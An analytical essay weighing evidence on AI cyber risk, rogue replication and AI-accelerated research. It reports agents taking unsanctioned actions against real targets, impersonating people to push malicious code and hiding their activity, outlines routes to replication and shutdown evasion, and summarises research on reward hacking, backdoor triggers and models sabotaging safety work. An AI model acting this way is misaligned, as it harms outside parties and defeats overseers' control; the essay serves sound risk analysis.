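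Both incidents meet the condition of spread. Insurance Business' *How Anthropic’s Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears* reports analysts' concern that AI could produce something similar by finding and exploiting one flaw in software that thousands of organisations use. But neither incident is known to have caused mass deaths, and the damage from NotPetya would have to be at least ten times greater to reach OpenAI's economic threshold. Most victims recovered within days or weeks, and many could use paper, telephones and manual controls in the meantime.

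Large losses can also build up without any single disaster. Insured losses from ransomware rose from $500 million in 2019 to at least $4 billion a year in the early 2020s, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. Criminals caused these losses before AI models were much use for hacking. More losses of this kind would be a serious problem, but not the sudden mass harm that branch A predicts.

The states best able to carry out a deadly cyberattack have had reasons to hold back, while groups that want to kill large numbers of people have mostly lacked the skill. If AI gives such groups the skill, the lack of mass deaths so far becomes less reassuring. They would still need to keep vital services down long enough to kill many people, for instance by damaging equipment that takes months to replace. The record therefore supports a low risk estimate for ordinary criminals better than it does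 for a determined group with new abilities.

### Whether defenders can repair systems in time

Defenders can use the same models, but Murray and colleagues left defensive use out of their estimates because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. The Casualty Actuarial Society describes a growing view that AI may help defence more than offence. A good argument for this view is that maintainers can search their own code before they release it, and once they repair a flaw, no attacker can use it against an updated machine. An attacker needs only one flaw, but a thorough search could leave far fewer to find. Anthropic's Project Glasswing relies on this reasoning.

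The usual reply is that finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Someone has to report the flaw, the developer has to write and release a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Once the flaw is public, attackers can exploit it on any machine that hasn't been updated. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns of a "discovery boom" in which models find flaws faster than people can fix them.

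According to 2023 guidance from British authorities, which Murray and colleagues used for their baseline, criminals often had a working exploit less than a week after a patch came out, because the patch revealed where the flaw was. Four months later, 10% of devices might still be unpatched. A hospital using one of those devices would be exposed for more than three months, even though the maintainers had already released a fix.

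Evidence from 2026 suggests that defenders are not yet ready for the surge in discovered flaws. Maintainers had repaired only a tiny share of Mythos Preview's finds by April. That was an early count, and some delay is normal, but CyberScoop reported experts' warnings that businesses and governments were poorly placed to absorb so many new flaws. The jump in recorded flaws that spring can help defenders, since they can't fix a flaw until someone finds it, but each flaw also means another update for every user of the software.

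The balance probably differs between kinds of system. A browser that updates itself may become safer within days of a flaw's discovery. A power station or hospital scanner may have to wait for a patch until staff can safely switch it off, and some old equipment never receives one. Branch A depends mostly on these slow systems, because they are the ones whose failure could kill people. The number of flaws AI finds is therefore a worse measure of the danger than how long operators of vital systems take to install a patch and how long attackers now need to turn a published patch into a working exploit.

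## From hacking ability to a system that cannot be stopped

In Branch B of the example argument, the AI system itself acts outside its instructions and people then fail to stop it, so this branch doesn't require an extortion gang or a hostile state. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI treats unauthorised action by the model and malicious use by people as separate pathways to severe cyber harm, and wants safeguards against both.

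Hacking skill could help a system escape control. A system that can break into computers could use the computing power of machines it was never given access to, put copies of itself on them, and make those copies hard for the machines' owners to remove. But skill alone isn't enough. The log-collecting agent broke into a server, and the agent's owner could still have switched it off a minute later. For branch B, the agent would have to do much more than that without being asked, have other machines to run on, and keep running while people tried to remove it.

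### The rogue replication argument

In 2024, METR described a threat model, or account of how a harm could come about, that it called rogue replication. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A copy of a capable model starts running where its developer can't switch it off.
2. The copy gets money or computing power.
3. It uses these to run more copies.
4. The copies survive when people try to find them and shut them down.
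5. Eventually there are enough of them to do great damage.

Hacking could help with any of these steps, but the early ones don't depend on it. If a thief stole the model's weights or a developer published them, the model wouldn't need to break out. An agent could get money through fraud or ordinary paid work.

Step 4 determines whether people can still stop the system, which depends on whether it copies itself faster than people remove the copies. If each copy sets up an average of 1.2 new ones before somebody removes it, a hundred copies become about 620 after ten rounds. If the average is 0.8, the hundred shrink to about 11 in the same number of rounds. Better hacking raises the average, while alert defenders and scarce hardware lower it, so the same model could spread under some conditions and die out under others.

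The last step requires harmful behaviour as well as many copies. A thousand copies that paid for rented servers would be outside anyone's control but would do little damage unless they also attacked something.

### Testing the parts of replication

Releasing a model to test the whole sequence would be unsafe, so AISI tests parts of it. Its RepliBench benchmark covers separate tasks that replication would require, such as obtaining computing power and installing a copy of a model on it. By AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60%.

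An agent's chance of replicating itself can differ greatly from its 60% average success rate on the component tasks. If replication required four such tasks, and the agent had a 60% chance of completing each regardless of the others, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. The true figure could be higher, because an agent could retry tasks it failed. It could also be close to zero, because the 60% average could include a required task that the agent never completes.

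According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI saw early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model it tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. OpenClaw did not get out of the sandbox, but an agent that can work out who is running it is better placed to resist them.

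The evidence that AI models can break into networks is now much stronger. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's December results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger protections than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

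The results have some important limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the network's Windows protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network's machines had automated protection, but there were no security staff to respond to an attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI also didn't test whether a model could stay in a network after people notice it. The results therefore support the claim that a system could gain access, but provide little evidence about step 4.

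### AISI's 122 runs in July 2026

A skilled system might still never try any of this. Some of the best evidence about what models do unprompted comes from an accident during a routine evaluation in July, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The evaluation compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

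Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

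The one-in-five figure may mislead because the runs were not fully independent. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind.

The setup also made such behaviour more likely. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

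According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain what agents were allowed to do on the internet. A human tester would hardly need to be told not to deceive strangers, and AISI had assumed much the same of models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend).

It is less clear what the agents believed, and AISI calls the evidence mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes written reasoning in which one agent called GitHub, the site hosting the project, "genuinely real". Yet the same agent apparently concluded that the developers there were part of the test scenario.

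The agents' goals also matter for branch B. AISI concluded that they acted as they did to complete the assigned task. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted.

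A system could end up beyond control without wanting freedom, though. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that training rewards models for pursuing solutions aggressively, which could give a model a reason to seize more computing power if that would help with a hard task. Such a model could plausibly also resist shutdown, since it can't finish a task after someone switches it off, but the July runs don't provide an example of this.

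The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. The agents were easy to stop once staff knew about the activity, but they had been able to act for up to three days before then. AISI had no purpose-built monitoring of the evaluation as it ran, and is now adding it.

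### Astra's attacks in simulation

AISI later tested OpenAI's models for similar behaviour in a simulation, again with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, before its release, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people then install.) The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

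AISI then changed the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. This is worse than the July behaviour in one respect, because unclear permission no longer explains it.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. I expect most employees who got such a reply would check again before attacking a stranger's software.

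OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Astra never misbehaved in the company's honeypot tests, whereas Sol often did, and Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in the simulated coding tasks. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings.

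Both sets of results could be right, since a model might behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work but worse during a hard hacking exercise, where attacking is already part of the task. The results also measure somewhat different things, because AISI's 29.2% counts completed attacks and so reflects skill as well as propensity. If Sol had tried just as often but failed more, it would still have scored lower. However, AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate in general, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

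In general, a model's skill doesn't explain what it tends to do either. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, including attacks on systems that weren't the target, and concluded that training methods substantially affect how a model cheats.

### What the test conditions do to the inference

Switching off the classifiers removes a barrier that could stop a model's attempts from succeeding, but it doesn't give the model a new aim. Ordinary customers use a version of Astra with safeguards designed to block attacks on outsiders, so 29.2% can't be the rate at which Astra would carry out such attacks in their hands. The figure is better evidence of what the model tends to do when nothing blocks it.

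That condition is relevant to branch B because a copy running outside its developer's control would probably have no such classifiers. Agents inside a research laboratory may not have them either, and AISI warns that harm may now come from capable agents in internal or privileged settings as well as from misuse of public models.

The effect of the simulation is harder to judge. A model that notices the simulation might attack because nobody can get hurt, or hold back because somebody is testing it. AISI considers this the main limitation of the Astra results, and says only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

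The July runs took place on the real internet, so the targets were real, but it is still unclear whether the agents believed they were. Anthropic reports a similar problem with four earlier incidents, in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access but was in fact online. If a model attacks a real company that it believes to be imaginary, this shows that its judgement about what is real can't serve as a safeguard, but not that it would attack a company it believed to be real.

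Anthropic has some evidence of how common this is outside such tests. It searched its past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents again, all from cyber evaluations built by the same partner, and no others of similar severity. If the review was reliable, behaviour this serious is very rare and depends heavily on circumstances. But the review relied on a model to recognise misconduct by other models, so I wouldn't treat its result as an exact count.

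### The claim that a swarm could take over the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. One of his two main reasons was the Hugging Face incident, in which many agents worked together as a swarm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his argument that a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would reach OpenAI's economic threshold for severe harm.

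Amodei's period runs from about March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right. His sentence is about what a swarm "could be capable of", so it could turn out to be true even if no swarm ever tried. A forecast of actual catastrophe depends on several premises all being true.

One assumption is that hacking ability keeps growing quickly. The Zero Energy results support this, since two models solved a range in 2026 that their recent predecessor couldn't solve at all. But a simulated network without defenders is very different from the whole internet, and Astra failed most of Irregular's Medium and Hard challenges that September.

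Another possibility is that misalignment stays at a similar level while ability grows. The results on Astra conflict, so they don't settle whether this is true. Amodei answers the idea that one careless company was to blame by saying that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He also assumes that agents will again have the opportunity. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who says that the agents did exactly what they were trained to do and that their sandboxes' security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne calls the Hugging Face hack negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. I think this is a better objection to the word "rogue" than to the worry itself, because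 a victim suffers the same damage whether the agent rebelled or took its task too literally. Better sandboxes would reduce the risk, but if negligence is enough to let agents out, some danger will remain as long as people are negligent.

Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, asked security specialists about the premise that anyone could take over "the entire internet". Numa Dhamani of iVerify said this would be nearly impossible and very expensive because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

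Great damage might not require anything so complete. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect, and that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. This claim is more believable than Amodei's, but it doesn't include what would make the swarm unstoppable. The scenario looks more like a very bad CrowdStrike outage caused by an attacker.

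The botnet also has to be persistent. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing power. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor it and cut it off, and even with an open model somebody still has to pay for the hardware.

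His objection is strongest if every hijacked machine has to run its own copy of the model. A few copies might instead direct many machines running ordinary malicious software, which needs far less hardware. Sabin mentions a demonstration by researchers at the company Calif, who used AI models to help build a worm that could spread by itself between accounts on the messaging service WeChat. People directed that work, so it isn't evidence about propensity, but it does suggest that the software that spreads needn't contain the model. The few copies directing the machines would then be the weak point, and defenders would have to find them.

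Greg Notch of the security company Expel objected that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show how they get "from the concept to reality". Amodei gave few specifics about how a takeover would happen, so outsiders can't tell which of these premises he is confident in.

### How nobody might be able to switch a system off

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, gives more of the missing steps. In his account, reported by Gulf News, an AI system that would bend the rules to reach its goals arranges to run on a cloud company's hardware, where its original developer can no longer switch it off. The system either pays for the service itself or runs at the expense of customers who don't know it is there. It then spreads by hacking more hardware or getting hold of money such as Bitcoin.

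The account assumes that the system can obtain a working copy of itself to run elsewhere. To do that, it would need its own weights, which developers have strong commercial reasons to guard. If an agent only rents a server and keeps calling its developer's model over the internet, the developer can still stop it by cutting the connection.

Aguirre's conclusion that "there's no one to turn you off" also depends on the system going unnoticed. The cloud company can always switch off its own machines, but it may have no reason to if the bills are paid and nothing looks wrong. Once people notice the system, it can avoid shutdown only if it has spread to more places than they can clear. An agent that is attacking power grids has probably been noticed, so it would need to have spread that widely, unlike one that is quietly renting a single server.

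Motive is another gap. Aguirre says that an AI system might have no clear reason to hack a hospital, and finds it easier to imagine human adversaries using AI against critical infrastructure for money or political ends, which would again fall under branch A. An uncontrolled system might still cause mass harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, but that claim needs a separate argument.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University whom Gulf News also quotes, doubts the premise that a model could spread. He would find such fears more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems and keep "popping up" elsewhere each time people shut it down. AISI's tests provide some of that evidence, but only for separate tasks in controlled conditions.

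Thickstun also called the scenario completely unrealistic at present because today's best models need massive data centres to run, and very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. This may overstate the difficulty, since one copy needs far less hardware than a service with millions of users. Smaller models need even less, and open models have been only months behind the leading ones at hacking. But a system that moves to a smaller model loses some of the skill it would need to keep itself running, while one that stays large can run only on a limited number of powerful machines, whose owners can shut them down.

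## From code generation to AI research that outruns oversight

Branch C of the example argument needs no hacking. AI developers write a great deal of software, including the programs that train and test their models, so a model that writes good code can help to build its successor. The branch has five steps:

1. AI systems write much of a developer's code.
2. The developer gets more research done.
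3. Better models arrive sooner than they otherwise would.
4. Those models speed up research again, so the gains feed on themselves.
5. People can no longer check and control the models as fast as new ones arrive.

Most of the figures people quote for this branch measure only one of these steps, usually the share or amount of code.

### From more code to more research

Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Google says AI writes 75% of its code. These shares don't show how much faster the work goes. If an engineer used to write ten small programs a week and a model now writes eight of them, the model's share is 80%, but the engineer still finishes ten a week unless they spend the saved time on new work.

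Each person at Anthropic now produces about eight times as much code as before. Other studies found smaller increases. A 2026 study by He and colleagues found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Each release may now contain more, but the gap suggests that other work, such as testing code or deciding what to build, often limits how quickly software is released.

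Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled how so much extra code could affect research. If researchers spent half their time on code and half on other work that couldn't go faster, and each project needed a fixed amount of both, even instant coding would only double their output, and they would have no use for more than twice the code. An eightfold increase in code suggests that they now use it for things they would once have skipped, such as trying out less promising ideas. Kwa presents the model as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

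Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. It measures research more directly than a count of lines of code does, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and some of the work Claude leads may contribute little to the next model.

At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) discusses. The chart shows how much AI the researchers use but not how much it helps their work.

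In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

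A direct test gave a more modest result, with AI models making only small contributions. The Decoder reports that METR had six models work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with a budget of up to $10,000. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took them roughly 16 hours. The AI models started from a record set in March 2026, when the training was already highly optimised, so the test is weak evidence about easier problems or newer models.

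### Whether better models arrive sooner

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the third step: AI assistance doubling the pace at which capabilities improve, so that two years of progress take one. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less sure and called it plausible that Anthropic had exceeded that factor. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling due to AI, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

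The best later evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The size of the speed-up depends on the models and methods used.

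| Estimate | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* |
| 1.7 times | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Infobae |
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's index, including newer unreleased models | Infobae |
| 1.4 times | Models from other developers included | Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* |
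| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | Lorica |
| About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) | METR's overall judgement | thezvi |

All these figures are for tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may overstate progress on messier work. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Much of the argument also depends on the unreleased models. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

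Research can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could give others a road map for going faster. This is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important number.

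People still direct AI research. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 9 November, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the filing is a forecast, so it doesn't show that AI has already doubled the pace.

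Publicly available models are also becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about METR's own tests.

### When the gains feed on themselves

People call this step recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term means. A note published by METR (2026) in July points out that some people use it for any feedback from better models to further improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), by nine economists including the two who wrote the note, therefore avoids it as a technical term and asks whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

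The condition is easiest to see in a simplified version, which leaves out much of the economists' detail:

growth rate of A = k × A^(φ − β)

Here A is the ability of AI systems. The exponent φ represents how strongly better AI speeds up research, and β how quickly further improvements become harder to find. k covers everything else, such as chips and staff. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same two opposing effects, with self-improvement speeding up progress and diminishing returns slowing it down.

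Suppose φ is 0.5 and β is 0.8. Each time A doubles, the growth rate falls to about 81% of its previous value, since 2^(−0.3) is roughly 0.81. AI is helping, but progress slows unless the company adds chips or people. If φ is 1 and β is still 0.8, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%, and progress keeps accelerating even if k stays the same. In this version, the loop sustains itself only if φ is greater than β.

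Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. A shortage of data, computing power or experiments could also make an acceleration fade. But the two economists don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their numerical estimates as a very loose first draft. They are least sure how much the search for better algorithms speeds up as models improve, which is the main thing one would need to know to estimate φ.

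*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples. Several observers think agents can so far reach only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. If they are right, a new agent could produce a burst of progress and then run out of improvements it can make, so fast progress in the first month would not reliably predict progress over the following year.

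METR's finding that the pace has doubled doesn't establish whether φ is greater than β, because a tool that doubled the speed of research once and never improved would have the same effect. The loop sustains itself only if improvements in AI keep raising the pace. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power, experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

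Some forecasters think the loop is close anyway. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, or 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

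They reach that date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gives mid to late 2027, extending Anthropic's ratings of automated work gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, much of it covering only a year or so, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. Their surprise is still informative, because they already expected fast progress and the evidence led them to expect even faster progress.

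OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". This doesn't contradict METR's findings, which mostly concern people working with AI assistance. AI research can also accelerate before it is fully automated, and METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

### Whether oversight keeps up

A shorter wait between models leaves less time to check each one. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how every round of the loop could reduce the time to verify that a model is safe before it helps build the next. If a thorough check takes two months, a developer that releases a new model every six months has time for it, but one that releases a model every six weeks would release the next before the check is complete.

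Automation may also speed up oversight. OpenAI wants automated researchers to work on alignment, under human supervision, as well as on making models more capable. Oversight falls behind only if it speeds up less than model development, and none of the code or productivity figures measures that difference.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Research can therefore move fast while current risk is low, for instance if people still direct the work and can stop it.

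Anthropic has nevertheless started to slow the loop down. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Amodei promised in a 30 November essay that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, though he recommended 60 to 90. If a new model arrives every four months, a two-week wait lengthens the cycle by about 12%. The wait would matter more if the cycle shrank to a few weeks, when people would most need the time.

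Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay freed staff for security and monitoring, and helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is a good argument for delays, but it also shows that the company had a large backlog of security work.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit on the models themselves. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, starts from the idea that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's two principles are that there should be changing limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate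 adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other evaluations, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a lower number is better. Perplexity gives developers a common scale, but it doesn't measure how a model compares with people at research or persuasion, so the limit "relative to people" also needs other tests.

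For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the main criterion to be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This addresses branch C more directly than a count of AI-written code could, because branch C concerns the failure of that oversight. OpenAI also wants the standards to apply across the industry, and cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as one reason, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

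Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The limits would rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow, and Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. A moving limit can still restrain a developer, depending on who decides when it moves. If each developer judges its own safeguards, Downes is probably right.

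### How training on code can change other behaviour

Code generation is also linked to loss of control regardless of the pace of research, because some kinds of training on code can make a model behave badly in situations unrelated to code.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security hole. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, claiming, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of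 the time.

Betley and colleagues used three comparisons to find the cause. A model they fine-tuned on secure code showed practically no misalignment, so practice at coding wasn't the problem. A model fine-tuned on the same insecure code also showed practically none when the user in its training examples had asked for the code for a security class. A third model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, complied more readily than the insecure-code model but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions, so a weaker tendency to refuse doesn't fully explain the effect.

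In a further experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The model gave misaligned answers mainly when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it would have found a well-behaved model.

Developers don't normally train models on thousands of deliberate security holes, but models do learn to cheat on coding tasks. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew could be cheated this way. One trick was to make the program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed, so the model received the reward without solving the task.

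When the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other ways that nobody had trained it to. In one test, researchers asked it to help with code for a safety research project, including a tool to detect cheating, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When asked about its goals, it often reasoned about hiding its real aims behind a harmless answer. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it worked as an agent.

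MacDiarmid and colleagues report that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting cut misalignment by 75 to 90%. The model still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread much less. This fits the security-class comparison, where the same code also had a different effect when the instructions made it legitimate.

Later work confirmed that the effect occurs in other models and with training data other than code. In *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) produced the effect with other kinds of harmful training data, such as bad medical advice. To train a model to give bad advice only in medicine, the researchers had to penalise it for changing elsewhere. General misbehaviour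 fitted the training data more efficiently and was more stable, which may be why ordinary training tends to produce it.

*The persona selection model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers another explanation. It argues that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one character, the assistant. An assistant that secretly gives users dangerous code resembles a malicious person, so training on such examples also makes other malicious behaviour more likely. Someone who supplies the same code for a class doesn't seem malicious. The theory explains the comparisons well, but it is still an interpretation of what happens inside the model.

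These experiments are strong evidence that training a model for one task can change how it tends to behave on others, but the rates apply only to the models, questions and training data tested. They don't show that models become misaligned as they get better at programming, since the model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. They also don't show that a model that talks about enslaving humans has gained any means of doing so.

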